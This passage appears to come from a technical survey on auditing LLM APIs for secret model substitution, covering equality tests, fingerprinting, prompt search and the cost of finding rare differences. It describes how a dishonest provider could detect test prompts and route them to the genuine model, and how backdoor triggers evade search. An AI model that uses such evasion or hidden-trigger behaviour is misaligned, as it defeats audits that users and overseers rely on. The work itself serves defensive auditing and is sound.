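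Hu and colleagues derived the correction but chose not to use it in their main method. DistDNA identifies an unknown model by finding the nearest of 115 stored models, using four answers to each of 20 prompts, and picks the right one 81% of the time without a trained classifier. Noise from the unknown model's answers doesn't change which stored model is nearest, because it adds the same amount to every distance. Noise from the stored models' answers can affect the ranking, since some models vary more than others. But estimates of that noise are themselves noisy, and subtracting them improved identification in some trials and worsened it in others.

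The same paper shows how misleading an uncalibrated distance can be. The researchers compared batches of 32 fingerprints using a squared Hellinger distance scaled to run from 0 to 1. Changing top-p, a setting that restricts the draw to the most likely tokens, from 1 to 0.9 gave an average distance of 0.77, only slightly more than the 0.73 between two independent batches from the same model at the same settings. With 64 fingerprints per batch, the distance for the top-p change fell to 0.60.

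Removing the bias matters more when the goal is to report how far an endpoint is from the reference. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) sorts an endpoint's answers into a few categories and estimates the KL divergence from the reference's known probabilities. It then simulates 20,000 sets of answers from the reference, computes the average divergence that chance produces, and subtracts it. Some results are negative, and the paper keeps them. An endpoint identical to the reference should average zero, and replacing negative results with zero would raise that average.

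### Model Equality Testing

Counting answers works for heads or tails but not for paragraphs. Model Equality Testing, the method of Gao and colleagues, handles longer answers by measuring how similar they are. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the reference's answers to one prompt and y₁, …, yₙ the endpoint's. The estimated squared MMD is

[Σ_{i≠j} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + Σ_{i≠j} k(yᵢ, yⱼ)] / (n(n − 1)) − 2 Σ_{i,j} k(xᵢ, yⱼ) / n²,

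and the test averages this over the prompts. The first two sums leave out the comparison of each answer with itself, which removes the bias that Hu and colleagues describe. A large value means that answers from the same side resemble each other more than answers from opposite sides do.

The similarity score k is the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where two answers have the same token. If each word is a token, "The sky is blue" and "The sky is gray" match at three positions. "The sky is blue" and "Today the sky is blue" match at none, because the extra word shifts the rest by one position.

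The Hamming kernel is quick to compute, but it can give an MMD of zero for two different models. Suppose one model answers "red car" or "blue van" equally often and another answers "red van" or "blue car" equally often. The models never give the same answer, so TV is 1. But each word is equally common at each position under both models, so the MMD is zero. An exact-match kernel, which scores 1 for identical texts and 0 for all others, avoids this problem but fails on small samples of long answers, because hardly any two are identical. In one comparison on the same prompts, the Hamming test detected a 4-bit version of Llama-3 8B 93% of the time, and the exact-match test 5%.

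Gao and colleagues get p-values in two ways. They can draw both sets of answers from the reference, compute the statistic, and repeat this 1,000 times, which requires many reference answers. Or they can shuffle the answers they already have, as in the permutation test above. Shuffling can reduce the test's power, though the two methods performed similarly in their checks.

In the main experiments, models continued 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages, with up to 50 tokens per answer and a temperature of 1. The altered versions included quantized models and models with a watermark, a slight bias in word choice that lets a provider recognize its own text. With an average of ten answers per prompt from each model, the test's median power was 77.4%. When the researchers compared each of eight full-precision models with itself, the test wrongly reported a difference between 4% and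 7% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

Power varied widely around the median. The test detected an 8-bit version of Llama-3 70B every time, but an 8-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B only 8% of the time, barely above its false positive rate. It was also weak at telling 16-bit weights (fp16) from the original 32-bit weights, and extra answers raised its power only slowly. Some other tests reached full power on that comparison with enough answers, so the difference is real and the Hamming kernel is poor at detecting it. Replacing one model with another was much easier to detect. Power was 100% for every pair except those within the Llama family, where it fell as low as 53%.

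In the summer of 2024, the group tested 31 endpoints that served Llama models. They treated both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as acceptable, so the test rejected an endpoint only if it differed from both at the 1% level. They also repeated each test on new samples and failed an endpoint only if at least half the repeats rejected it. Repeating the tests was a sensible precaution because, on one set of coding prompts, the test rejected the reference's own 32-bit weights 10% of the time instead of the intended 1%.

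Eleven endpoints failed: all four at Amazon Bedrock, all four at Perplexity, two at Groq and one at Fireworks. An endpoint can fail the test without giving worse answers. The Fireworks endpoint solved 68% of the coding problems, compared with 67% for the reference and 6% for Perplexity's version of the same model. The services and models have changed since these tests.

### One request per prompt

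Asking the same question ten times uses up the budget on a few prompts. A dishonest provider could also recognize the repetition and answer those requests with the genuine model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each prompt to the endpoint only once, and generate 100 answers to it with the reference model on the tester's own computer.

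The test scores every answer using the reference's token probabilities. At each position, the tester ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely and notes the rank of the token that appears. The answer's score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so an answer of only top-ranked tokens scores zero. The tester then finds the share r of the reference's 100 answers that score lower than the endpoint's answer, breaking ties at random.

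If the two models are the same, the endpoint's answer is just one more draw from the reference, and r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the endpoint tends to choose tokens that are unlikely under the reference, the values of r pile up near 1. To measure this, the tester sorts the values for all n prompts, from r₍₁₎ to r₍ₙ₎, and computes the Cramér–von Mises statistic,

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)².

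This compares the sorted values with evenly spaced ones. With four prompts, for example, the evenly spaced values are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875.

Zhu and colleagues gave each test 100 requests to the endpoint. Their rank test used 100 prompts once each, and the MMD test used 10 prompts ten times each. They varied the share of requests that a different model answered, from none to all, and averaged each test's power over that range. Against a 4-bit version of Gemma-2 9B, the rank test averaged 0.39 and the MMD test 0.21. The gap was much smaller for a 4-bit Llama model (0.64 against 0.63), and neither test could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma or Mistral.

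The comparison changes both the number of prompts and the statistic, so it doesn't isolate the value of asking once. Results from a third method suggest that the statistic matters. This method used the same answers and scores as the rank test but pooled the scores from all prompts before comparing the two sides, and its average power against the 4-bit Gemma was only 0.02. Some prompts lead to more surprising answers than others, and ranking within each prompt removes that variation.

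When the total number of answers is fixed, it is sometimes better to ask fewer prompts several times each than to ask more prompts once. In a DistDNA experiment with 30 models and 80 answers per fingerprint, a trained classifier identified 99.8% of models from 16 answers to each of 5 prompts, and 92.4% from one answer to each of 80 prompts. DistDNA estimates the unknown model's distribution on every prompt, which is hard with one answer per prompt. The rank test needs less data per prompt because it only ranks one answer among 100 from the reference.

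The rank test needs token probabilities from the reference model, so the tester usually has to run that model locally. The test also reduces each answer to one score, so it can miss a change that leaves the distribution of scores the same. Zhu and colleagues have not tried it against a provider who knows the method and reroutes the prompts most likely to reveal a difference.

### Training a classifier to spot the difference

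A tester can train a classifier to find whatever separates the two models, instead of choosing a statistic. Hasan did this with two Qwen models, a "teacher" with 3 billion weights and a "student" with 0.5 billion. Hasan trained the student on the teacher's answers to 4,000 prompts, a process called distillation, and compared the two models on 1,000 other prompts.

One observer was a Llama judge that received a prompt with both models' answers and had to pick the teacher's. Such judges often favor the first answer, so Hasan showed each pair in both orders and kept only the cases where the judge picked the same answer both times. In those cases, the judge was right 65.8% of the time before distillation and 58.1% after it, so its distinguishing advantage fell from 0.158 to 0.081.

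These figures include only the prompts on which the judge was consistent, which were 64% of the total before distillation and 53% after. If the judge guessed at random on the rest, its advantage across all prompts would be about 0.10 before and 0.04 after. The judge also had an easier task than the observer in the one-answer guessing game, because it could compare the two answers side by side.

Hasan's trained classifiers are closer to that game, since they take one prompt and one answer as input. Their accuracy can't exceed (1 + average TV)/2, so an accuracy of a implies an average TV of at least 2a − 1, apart from sampling error. Before distillation, a classifier based on the language model DistilBERT reached 77.8%, which implies an average TV of at least 0.56. A classifier based on RoBERTa, a similar model, reached only 58.4% on the same pair. That result alone would show only that the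 average TV was at least 0.17.

A weak classifier therefore gives only a lower bound on how far apart the models are. Its errors may mean that the answers are hard to tell apart, or that it hasn't learned the features that distinguish them. Hasan's second pair of models, from the Llama family, shows this more clearly. After distillation, RoBERTa's accuracy was 49.9%, no better than guessing, but DistilBERT still reached 54.5%. With 2,000 test answers, the standard error is about one percentage point, so DistilBERT's result is unlikely to be luck. The test answers must come from prompts that the classifier didn't see in training, or it could score well by memorizing the training examples.

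### Calibrating for providers who run a model differently

Comparing the reference with itself shows how much difference chance alone can produce when both sides use the same settings. But honest providers run the same model with different default temperatures, penalties for repeated words or system prompts, often without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore counts an endpoint as honest if any configuration on a list of legitimate ones could explain its answers. The researchers ran the claimed model locally in 16 to 19 configurations, found the 95th percentile of the test statistic for each, and used the highest as the threshold.

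This much stricter standard makes substitutions harder to detect. The researchers adapted the MMD and rank tests to it and simulated an endpoint that secretly used another model for 10% of 200 requests. The answers were short, and neither test detected the substitution in any trial.

API-TAIL's own method relies on the fact that changing the settings tends to shift all the answers together, while occasional substitution adds a few odd ones. It scores how surprising each answer is under the claimed model, in standard deviations above what that model would typically produce. It then finds the single temperature that brings the scores as a whole closest to zero, which removes most of the effect of the provider's settings. Finally, it counts the answers that still score above 3. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. With 200 requests, the method detected 10% substitution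 33% to 100% of the time for the main substitutes.

Even so, API-TAIL's power can depend on who serves the substitute model. With default settings and longer answers, it detected 10% substitution by an older Qwen model 69% of the time when the answers came from one provider, but 0% of the time when they came from the developer's own platform.

### Common errors

The simplest mistake is to collect too few answers. With three answers from each side, there are only 20 ways to split the six into two groups of three. Swapping the groups gives an equally large gap, so a two-sided permutation test on one prompt can never produce a p-value below 0.10. Ten answers from each side can produce a significant result, but the test may still have little power. If the true rates of heads were 60% and 84%, the exact test's power would be only about 9% with ten answers from each side, compared with roughly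 70% with 50.

Unequal settings cause the opposite problem, a rejection unrelated to the weights. Gao and colleagues' test almost always rejected a model when one side ran at a temperature of 1 and the other at 0.5 or 1.5. The researchers also had to match the chat template, the text that software wraps around a user's message before the model processes it. The standard template for Llama 3.1 included the current date, but providers' reported token counts showed that their templates did not, so the researchers switched to an older one for the reference.

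Formatting can matter just as much. Zhu and colleagues found that one Mistral endpoint left out the space at the start of each answer. The MMD test compared answers character by character, so the missing space shifted every character by one place, and the test rejected the endpoint every time. After they restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%. Providers can also cause false rejections by adding a system prompt.

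Running many tests produces false alarms even if each test is sound. Testing 12 endpoints on 8 sets of prompts takes 96 tests. If every endpoint serves the model it is supposed to and the limit is 5%, about 5 tests will fail by chance on average, and if the tests are independent, the probability of at least one failure is over 99%. The Bonferroni correction divides the limit by the number of tests, which here lowers it to about 0.0005. The heads-or-tails result (p-value 0.013) would then no longer count as a difference. A permutation test would also need more shuffles, because 1,000 shuffles can't establish a p-value much below 0.001.

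Wu and colleagues use Holm's method, which gives the same protection against false alarms as the Bonferroni correction and never finds fewer differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/96, the next with 0.05/95 and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. Chance does not plausibly explain the 11 failures that Gao and colleagues found among 31 endpoints. At a 1% limit, 31 honest endpoints would produce about 0.3 false alarms on average.

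The last common error is to conclude that two models are equal because the test didn't reject equality. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Model Equality Testing on "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and warns that passing the test doesn't certify that a service is honest. Suppose the reference and the endpoint each answer heads 30 times out of 50. The estimated TV is zero and the p-value is 1, but the 95% confidence interval still includes true differences of up to 0.19.

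To claim that two models are close, a tester has to choose a tolerance and collect enough answers to rule out a larger difference. For a tolerance of 0.05 on this prompt, that takes about 740 answers from each model, even if the two observed rates match exactly. The result would apply only to this prompt.

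## Searching for the prompts that separate two models best

To tell two models apart, a tester may need only a dozen answers to one prompt but thousands to another. A tester who can query both models can therefore save a lot of work by searching for better prompts before running the test.

### Ranking a pool of prompts

The simplest search needs only black-box access to both models. The tester collects prompts, which can come from a benchmark, real users or an AI agent that writes them. The tester then sends each prompt to both models several times, estimates the total variation distance (TV) between their output distributions, and keeps the prompts with the highest estimates. For long answers, a distance between the answers' embeddings can replace TV.

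The top prompts may all reveal the same difference, such as a difference in how two models answer questions about drug doses. *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (2024) picks instructions on which two models' answers differ most, so that people can judge which answer is better. It also favors instructions unlike those already chosen. *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (2025) scores whole sets of prompts rather than individual prompts. A program learns by trial and error to assemble a set. Its reward depends on how accurately the set identifies models, and is reduced for each prompt beyond the eighth.

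Ranking can't find a difference that no prompt in the pool brings out, such as a change that appears only after a secret phrase.

### Why the highest estimate is too high

Suppose two identical models answer heads half the time on each of 1,000 prompts, and a tester samples 50 answers per prompt from each model. The gap between the two observed rates has a standard error of √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.1. The largest of 1,000 such gaps, in either direction, is typically about 3.4 standard errors. The prompt with the largest gap will therefore have an estimated TV of about a third, although the true TV is zero on every prompt. A permutation test on that prompt alone would give a p-value of about 0.001.

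This error can also hide real differences. Suppose the models differ on one of the 1,000 prompts, with rates of 40% and 60%. That prompt will have the largest estimated gap less than 10% of the time, because chance usually produces a larger gap on one of the other 999.

The remedy is to select prompts on one sample of answers and measure the difference on a fresh one. If the tester keeps the top 100 prompts, the one with the real difference will be among them about 64% of the time. The tester can then collect 400 new answers per prompt from each model. A true gap of 0.2 will almost always be significant in the new sample, even after a Bonferroni correction for 100 tests.

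A fresh estimate of TV still has a small upward bias. To avoid this, the tester can use the first sample to choose an answer that seems more common under the first model, and the second sample to estimate how much more common it is. This estimate averages zero when the models are identical, and its average never exceeds the TV on that prompt, which can't exceed the worst-case distance.

Testing the chosen questions on fresh answers corrects for luck in sampling, but not for tuning to the particular models used to choose them. Parikh chose one-word questions using half of each model's samples and scored them on the other half, but still expects their advantage to be smaller on new models.

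### Stimuli that make rival models disagree

Vision scientists worked on a similar problem before language models were widely used. They treat neural networks as theories of how people see, but very different networks often predict people's responses to ordinary images about equally well. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) proposed creating images on which the networks disagree. A program starts with random noise and gradually changes the image until two networks classify it differently. People then say what they see. The method doesn't require a correct label, because if one network classifies an image as a cat and the other as a dog, at least one is wrong. An adversarial example, an image altered to fool a network, may be less useful because it can fool both networks in the same way.

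The underlying principle is older. The 2024 paper on human evaluation credits it to Wang and Simoncelli (2008) and applies it to language models.

In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) compared six networks with the same basic architecture but different training. They asked 864 participants to rank pairs of faces by how different the two faces looked, then compared the rankings with the networks' predictions. With randomly chosen computer-generated faces, all seen from the front, no network predicted the rankings significantly better than any other. With face pairs designed to make the networks disagree, two of the six did significantly worse than the other four.

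Random stimuli are sometimes enough to tell models apart. With more realistic faces, randomly chosen pairs showed that one network predicted people's rankings better than the other five.

Stimuli chosen to make models disagree exaggerate how much the models differ overall. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) compares these stimuli to a magnifying glass, and uses accuracy on them to compare models but not as an absolute benchmark. Prompts chosen this way also exaggerate differences. A total variation distance (TV) of 0.9 on a prompt found by searching shows that the models differ, but not how often an ordinary user would get a different answer.

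### Finding the queries that carry signal

A tester who has many related models can learn which queries tend to separate them, and then use those queries on a new model. Helm and colleagues studied collections of models that fall into two classes, such as those trained on a sensitive topic and those that weren't. Their discriminative factorization writes the squared distance between models f and f′ on query q as

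d²(f, f′; q) = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ(q) φ_ℓ(f, f′), with ℓ running from 1 to r.

Each ℓ is a direction in which the models can differ, and r, the rank, is the number of directions. The weight α_ℓ(q), between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the query brings out differences in direction ℓ, and φ_ℓ(f, f′) measures how far apart the two models are in that direction. If the models differ only in political knowledge and politeness, r is 2, and a question about election law might have a large weight for knowledge and a small one for politeness. A query whose weights are all zero carries no signal, because every model in the collection responds to it the same way.

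The researchers estimate the weights from a table of squared distances, with a row for each query and a column for each pair of models. They apply singular value decomposition, which writes the table as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern is one weight per query multiplied by one weight per pair, and its singular value measures its size. They estimate r from where the singular values drop most sharply.

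Suppose three queries give squared distances of 0.8, 0.4 and 0 for one pair of models, and 0.4, 0.2 and 0 for another. In a table with one column per pair, the second column is half the first, so one pattern explains the whole table. The first query has twice the weight of the second, and the third does not separate either pair. With only two models, the table has a single useful column, and the method ranks queries by distance, as the simple search does.

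In the main experiment, Helm and colleagues made 100 versions of a small Qwen model. They fine-tuned each one on 500 question-and-answer pairs through an adapter, a small set of extra weights. Half the versions were trained on no political material, and the other half on sets in which 10% to 100% of the examples were about politics and government. They then asked every version 100 political questions and 100 unrelated trivia questions. They trained a classifier on the answers of some versions and used it to classify the rest. With political questions, the classifier was right 70% of the time using one question, 80% using ten and 88% using fifty.

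The factorization found one main direction. It sorted the questions into "signal" and "no signal" without labels for which were political, and its sorting matched the researchers' with a balanced accuracy of 71% (chance would be 50%). The questions it marked as signal were more useful for classifying the models than random questions from the whole pool, but less useful than the political questions. Even the trivia questions gave better accuracy than chance, so nearly all real queries carry some signal.

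The method's accuracy also depends on the embedding used to measure distance. In another task, the two classes of models differed by one sentence in the system prompt. The method sorted them with a balanced accuracy of 71% using one embedding, but 46%, no better than chance, using another. The decomposition doesn't use the class labels, so it finds the largest differences among the models, which may not be the ones the tester cares about.

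The factorization also gives a query budget. Let ρ be the chance that a randomly drawn query has zero weight in a given direction. All m queries miss that direction with probability ρᵐ, and the chance that they miss at least one of r directions is at most rρᵐ. Helm and colleagues allow a total failure probability of δ, where failure means that even the best classifier built on the answers does no better than guessing. Half of δ covers missed directions, and the other half covers having too few labeled models. This gives

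m = ⌈ln(δ/(2r)) / ln ρ⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For r = 3, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the ratio is 4.79/0.105 = 45.4, so 46 queries are enough. If only half the queries missed each direction, 7 would do. Improving the pool of queries can therefore save more than relaxing the failure allowance. Doubling the allowance to 10% still leaves 39 queries.

The formula assumes that the tester has enough labeled models, and extra queries can't make up for having too few. In a simulation with ten directions and 100 models, about half the trials failed no matter how many queries the researchers used.

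### Choosing the next prompt from earlier answers

Hayashi's theorem that adaptive questioning brings no long-run gain applies only to testers who know both response distributions. A tester who doesn't know them can use each answer to help judge which prompts are worth repeating.

Bortolato (2026), in *Betting against the simulator*, tested this on an API that secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model. The tester has a copy of the advertised model and four prompts, which ask for a color, a number from 1 to 100, eight random digits or six coin flips. After each request, the tester generates eight answers to the same prompt from the local copy and places a bet that the API's answer will look different from those eight. A scoring rule, learned from earlier rounds, gives each of the nine answers a positive score, and the bet multiplies the stake by

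9 × (score of the API's answer) / (sum of all nine scores).

Suppose one answer scores 2 and the others score 1. The multiplier is 1.8 if the API gave the high-scoring answer and 0.9 if it didn't. If the API serves the advertised model, each of the nine answers is equally likely to be the API's, so the average multiplier is (1.8 + 8 × 0.9)/9 = 1. The bet is then fair, so a tester who starts with 1 unit has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Reaching 20 is therefore evidence of substitution at the 5% level, even if the tester checks after every answer.

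The tester can choose each prompt based on the results so far. Bortolato's rule favors prompts whose bets have succeeded, adds a bonus for those asked less often, and gives each prompt at least a tenth of the requests. This rule needed up to 61% fewer requests to detect substitution than choosing prompts at random. The reduction came mainly from asking for a color more often, because the substitutes differed most on that prompt. False alarms occurred in at most 5.3% of runs, consistent with the 5% limit. When the tester compared the API's answer with local answers to a different, randomly chosen prompt, every run ended in a false alarm.

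The fresh local answers also protect against a version of the selection error. In a separate simulation without language models, Bortolato trained an overly flexible classifier to tell real outcomes from simulated ones. Using its estimates directly as bets caused false alarms in 59% of runs, because the classifier had learned accidental patterns. With fresh simulated outcomes in the denominator, the false alarm rate for the same classifier was about 3%.

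When there are several candidate models, *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) picks the query on which the most plausible candidates disagree. It aims to find the best model with few labeled answers, but the same principle applies to identifying a model, because a query that all remaining candidates answer the same way can't narrow the list.

*AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) tries to identify the model behind a service, such as a shopping assistant, whose hidden system prompt changes its answers. It does this partly by writing new prompts based on those answers. First, an auxiliary model writes a question on the service's topic, and the tester compares the service's answer with those of the candidate models. Each candidate then continues the first part of the service's answer, and the tester compares the continuation with the rest of the original. Finally,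 the auxiliary model writes a follow-up question based on the service's answer, and both the service and the candidates respond. Starting from the service's own words gives the candidates some of the context that the hidden prompt created.

With three initial questions, which take six requests to the service, AdaptPrint picked the right model out of 27 in 80.6% of 216 trials. The best rival method, which uses fixed questions, was right in 48.1%. Most of this advantage came from handling unfamiliar system prompts. When the rival's stored profiles covered the other system prompts in the test and there were only 12 candidates, AdaptPrint scored 87.0% and the rival 78.2%.

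Adaptive follow-up questions account for only part of AdaptPrint's success. On their own, they identified the model in 67.6% of 216 trials, compared with 61.6% for the initial questions, a difference of 13 trials. The auxiliary model writes questions that follow naturally from the conversation, without looking for ones on which the candidates would disagree. A method that did both might do better.

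### Building prompts with gradients

A tester who has a model's weights can build a prompt token by token. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) describes the usual method, greedy coordinate gradient. The tester defines a loss, a number that is lower for better prompts. The method starts with an arbitrary prompt of fixed length and calculates the gradient, which estimates how replacing each token would change the loss. It then runs the model on the most promising replacements, keeps the prompt with the lowest loss and repeats. A tester who has both models' weights could use a loss that falls as the models' next-token distributions move apart.

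Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, need the weights of only one model. They want to know whether a suspect model was derived from a known base model, for example by fine-tuning or quantization. Their method, LLMPrint, chooses two tokens and searches for a prompt after which the base model slightly prefers one of them as the first token of its answer. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the scores of the preferred token and its rival, the loss is

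−ln σ(z⁺ − z⁻) + α|z⁺ − z⁻| + β max(0, ln Σₖ exp(zₖ) − z⁺),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), k runs over all other tokens, and α and β are positive constants. The first term rewards a preference for the chosen token, while the second keeps the preference small. With α = 0.3, for instance, these two terms balance when the preferred token is chosen 70% of the time that the model outputs one of the pair. The third term keeps the other tokens unlikely, so that the comparison stays meaningful.

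Small preferences tend to be specific to one model, so an unrelated model may well have the opposite preferences. But a small change to the base model can also reverse them, which is why similar near-ties are useful for detecting such changes. LLMPrint therefore uses about 300 prompts, counts how many preferences the suspect shares with the base model, and compares this count with the counts for models known to be unrelated.

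The researchers tested nearly 700 fine-tuned or quantized models derived from five base models. With black-box access, LLMPrint recognized between 81% and 98% of the derived models, depending on the base model and the type of change. It misidentified at most 1.5% of unrelated models as derived. Building the 300 prompts for Llama-3 8B took about 60 hours on one graphics processor. A black-box check then takes 30,000 requests, because each prompt needs 100 answers to show which token is more common. With access to token probabilities, the check takes only 300 requests.

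### Sampling the input space

The methods so far search for individual prompts. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Model-diff*, try to measure how two models differ across all the texts that either finds plausible. They measure plausibility by negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is low when the model gives a text a high probability. For each text, they calculate

D = NLL_A − NLL_B.

If A was trained on code and B on mathematics, the line "i=i+1" would probably have a strongly negative D, because it is normal code but a false equation.

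Model-diff works in four steps:

1. A program starts with random tokens and changes them step by step, producing texts whose NLL under A falls within a chosen range. It then corrects for having visited the likeliest texts too often, so that every text in the range counts equally.
2. The program runs B on a sample of these texts and records D for each.
3. It repeats both steps with the models swapped.
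4. It puts the two sets of counts on the same scale, using texts that fall within the range for both models, and people inspect the texts with the largest differences.

Liu and colleagues checked the method on eight-digit sequences. There are only 100 million of these, so a computer can test them all. They sorted the inputs into four groups by which model had proposed each one and which gave it the lower NLL. The sampled counts were in the ratio 1.00 : 0.75 : 0.55 : 0.75, close to the true ratio of 1.00 : 0.72 : 0.56 : 0.73.

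They then compared the small and medium versions of GPT-2 on texts of 25 tokens. Nearly every text that one model proposed had a higher NLL under the other. This is partly a selection effect, since the program searches for texts with a low NLL under the proposing model and will often find ones where it is unusually low. Some of the differences were related to subject matter. The texts that were much more probable under the small model included database material, while those that were more probable under the medium model included text about media decoders.

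These texts are also a source of prompts. If two models give a text different probabilities, they must give the next token different probabilities at some point in it, and the words before that point can serve as a prompt. That prompt may not be useful, though, because a token with a probability of 0.001 under one model and 0.00001 under the other changes D a lot but adds almost nothing to TV.

Model-diff needs both models' probabilities for every token in a text that the tester supplies, which usually means having the weights. The repeated sampling also makes it slower than ranking a pool.

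### Odd prompts and natural ones

Gradient methods often produce strings of tokens that no user would write. These prompts can be very sensitive because the search isn't restricted to ordinary language, but simple prompts can be sensitive too. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask models to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colors. Using five such prompts and 250 requests, they detected most substitutions among 16 models. Each test cost $0.003 to $0.048 for the four models they priced. The test also sometimes rejected an unchanged model after a minor change to its settings.

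Natural prompts are better for finding differences that affect users, since a difference in how often two models say "blue" may not matter to anyone. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) looked for realistic scenarios on which models disagreed. It tested five OpenAI models against the company's published rules for their behavior. Scenarios with high disagreement were 5 to 13 times as likely to be ones where all five frequently broke the rules. Disagreements between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet also revealed many unnecessary refusals.

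Odd prompts are also easier for a provider to recognize. Miao and colleagues warn that a dishonest service could inspect incoming prompts and send suspected tests to the advertised model. A filter for improbable text flagged 19% of LLMPrint's prompts for Llama-3 8B. Prompts in ordinary language can be flagged too. Li and colleagues used a filter that checks whether a question fits a service's purpose. It flagged 89% of the Wikipedia prompts from Model Equality Testing, but only 3 of the 54 questions AdaptPrint generated for specific services.

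A sensitive prompt can be less useful than a less sensitive one if the provider recognizes it as a test. If a provider sends a share s of the requests for a prompt to the genuine model, the TV on that prompt falls to 1 − s times its original value. An odd prompt with a TV of 0.4 that the provider recognizes 90% of the time therefore has an effective TV of only 0.04. A natural prompt with a TV of 0.1 that the provider never recognizes would be better, and would need only about a sixth as many requests if the answers are fairly evenly split.

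## What the search costs when differences are rare

A search can miss a real difference between two models for two reasons. Few prompts may reveal it, as when one model behaves differently only after a secret phrase, so the tester has to try many prompts. Or the difference may appear in only a few of the answers to a prompt, as when a model that almost always writes secure code writes an insecure line once in 100,000 attempts. The tester then has to repeat the same prompt many times or find a way to make the rare answer more common.

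### The chance that random prompts reveal a difference

Suppose a share p of all prompts reveals the difference, and the tester draws prompts at random. Each prompt misses with probability 1 − p, so m independent prompts all miss with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

P(hit) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

A 95% chance of a hit requires m = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) random prompts, which is close to 3/p when p is small. That is about 3,000 prompts if p is one in a thousand, and about 3 million if p is one in a million. Srivastava (2026) adds in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that at one in a thousand, the first hit comes after 1,000 prompts on average, while a 99% chance of a hit requires about 4,600. Helm and colleagues' budget formula uses the same calculation.

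The secret phrase in the earlier example also occurred in one prompt in a million, yet 2.3 million requests were enough for 95% accuracy. The observer needs only a 90% chance of finding the phrase, because an observer who doesn't find it guesses the unaltered model, which is correct whenever that model is answering.

The share p depends on where the prompts come from. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow. A driver in a snowy region meets those conditions on almost every trip. Similarly, if a difference affects one in 10,000 test prompts but one in ten of a customer's prompts, a test with 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing it, while the customer will probably run into it within a day.

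Both kinds of rarity can occur together. If a share p of prompts can reveal the difference, and each does so in a share r of its answers, a single request with a random prompt reveals it with probability pr. If the reference never gives the revealing answer, seeing it once is enough. With p = 0.001 and r = 0.01, a tester who sends 300,000 different prompts then has a 95% chance of seeing it, compared with 85% for one who sends 3,000 prompts 100 times each, because most of the repeats go to prompts that could never reveal anything. Repeats become necessary when both models sometimes give the answer and only its frequency differs.

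### One unknown prompt among many

The search is hardest when a single prompt reveals the difference and the models behave identically on all others. Let there be K candidate prompts, all equally likely to be the right one. Each miss rules out one candidate and gives no hint about the rest. After n different prompts, the tester has found the right one with probability n/K. If all n missed, a guess among the remaining K − n is right with probability 1/(K − n). The total chance of naming the right prompt is

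n/K + (K − n)/K × 1/(K − n) = (n + 1)/K.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, prove that no strategy can do better, even one that chooses each query based on earlier answers. Their theorem concerns programs that learn to act by trial and error, but the same counting argument applies to prompts. A 95% chance of finding a difference takes about 0.95K prompts.

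Suppose the secret is a phrase of four tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, which gives 50,000⁴ = 6.25 × 10¹⁸ candidates. At 1,000 requests per second, a tester could try every token in 50 seconds, every pair in 29 days, every three-token phrase in about 4,000 years, and every four-token phrase in about 200 million years.

Long prompts help if the phrase works anywhere in the text. A prompt of 10,000 tokens contains almost 10,000 overlapping four-token phrases, so it tests that many candidates at once. Shihab and colleagues show that if each query can test b candidates, the chance of success is at most (nb + 1)/K. With b = 10,000, the four-token search still takes about 20,000 years at the same speed.

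The tester needs still more answers if the two models differ on the right prompt only in how often they give a particular answer. Let β be the KL divergence between the models' answers on that prompt, with the reference's distribution first, and let K be the number of candidate prompts. Shihab and colleagues prove that the number of answers needed is at least proportional to K/β. Their proof implies a minimum of 0.89K/β for any test whose false-positive rate and rate of missed differences add up to at most one third. For a prompt that the reference refuses 2% of the time and the other model 5% of the time, β is about 0.012. If that prompt is one of 1,000 candidates, the tester needs at least 73,000 answers. Simple methods that scan the candidates one by one usually need several times more, because they must also guard against false alarms on the other 999.

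### When structure makes the search cheaper

These bounds assume that the model responds to a nearly correct phrase as it would to any other wrong phrase. If the model reacted visibly to each correct token of the four-token phrase, the tester could find the tokens one at a time with at most 4 × 50,000 = 200,000 prompts. If every answer ruled out half the remaining candidates, 63 prompts would be enough. Shihab and colleagues stress that a huge number of possibilities makes a search hard only if each query reveals little.

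Much of the evidence on how real models behave comes from backdoors, behaviors that someone trains into a model to appear only after a trigger, such as a particular word. These triggers are often less specific than their makers intended, so a search can find the backdoor through many different inputs. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that harmful answers still appeared when other words replaced the trigger, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

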